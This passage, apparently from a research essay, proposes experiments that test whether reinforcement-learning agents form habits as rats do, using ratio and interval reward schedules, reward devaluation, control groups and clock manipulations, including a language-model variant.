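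The experiment compared adjustable and fixed planning times only in environments where planning carried a penalty. It did not include a gate trained in a paused game, so it cannot show how much worse such training would have been. The gate's flexibility is also not evidence of goal-directed action, because a fixed rule such as "react at once when a ghost is near" could persist after the points in the game had lost their value.

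### Testing schedules and devaluation

None of these studies compared agents trained on ratio and interval schedules, and none devalued a reward after training. Sensitivity to a clock doesn't show whether an agent has formed a habit, since an agent could time its responses perfectly and still keep making them for a worthless reward, or ignore time and stop as soon as the reward lost its value. The machine experiments closest to a schedule test cover only parts of the question. Pednekar and colleagues' simulated cooks learned to use an oven with a hidden timer, and the agents that chose between a lever press and leisure all trained on a random ratio schedule.

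The simulated food box would be a suitable setting for a full test. One group of agents would train on the ratio schedule and another on the interval schedule, with a small penalty for each response so that agents could benefit from pausing. Some pairs of agents would have the same probability of reward per response and others the same reward rate, as in the animal experiments. Each group would need many agents trained separately from different random starting parameters, because even a thousand test episodes from one agent are observations of a single subject.

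The experimenter would also run both schedules with each of two clocks, one that stopped while the agent computed and one that kept running. Every action would have to take the same computing time, so that slow computation could not be mistaken for a learned pause.

Devaluation is harder to arrange. With fixed parameters, an agent that cannot take in a new value for the pellets would keep responding after either ratio or interval training. An agent that also has fixed parameters but was trained with changing values might stop after either. Both outcomes could hide an effect of the schedule.

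A possible compromise is to vary the value of items other than pellets during training. An agent with memory could start each episode by receiving a few free berries and the reward or penalty they brought, then decide whether to collect more. Pellets would always be worth 1 during training. In the test, the agent would first receive free pellets that brought a penalty. It would then have access to the food box, with no pellets or rewards arriving, and the experimenter would count its responses. For a control group, the free items would be berries that brought the penalty, and pellets would keep their value, following the logic of Adams and Dickinson's control group.

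Suppose the controls responded on 30% of steps after either kind of training. If agents tested after devaluation responded on 10% of steps after ratio training but 25% after interval training, the result would support the analogy. Equal reductions would count against it. The analysis would have to test the difference between the two reductions directly. The experimenter would also need to repeat the test at several stages of training, because rats' sensitivity to devaluation changes with practice.

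Changing the step rate after training could show whether an agent times its responses by counting steps or by using a clock. The agent could train on a fixed-interval schedule of 30 seconds at one step a second, with a clock reading among its inputs. The experimenter would then switch to two steps a second. An agent that counted steps would start responding after about 15 seconds, while one that used the clock would start after about 30.

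To match the rat experiments more closely, the experimenter could let a language model discover for itself that the reward has become worthless. For example, the model could try to spend its earned tokens in a shop that no longer accepts them, before it gets another chance to earn more. If the experimenter instead told the model that the reward was worthless, it might stop working for it because it had been trained to follow instructions, whatever schedule it had trained on.
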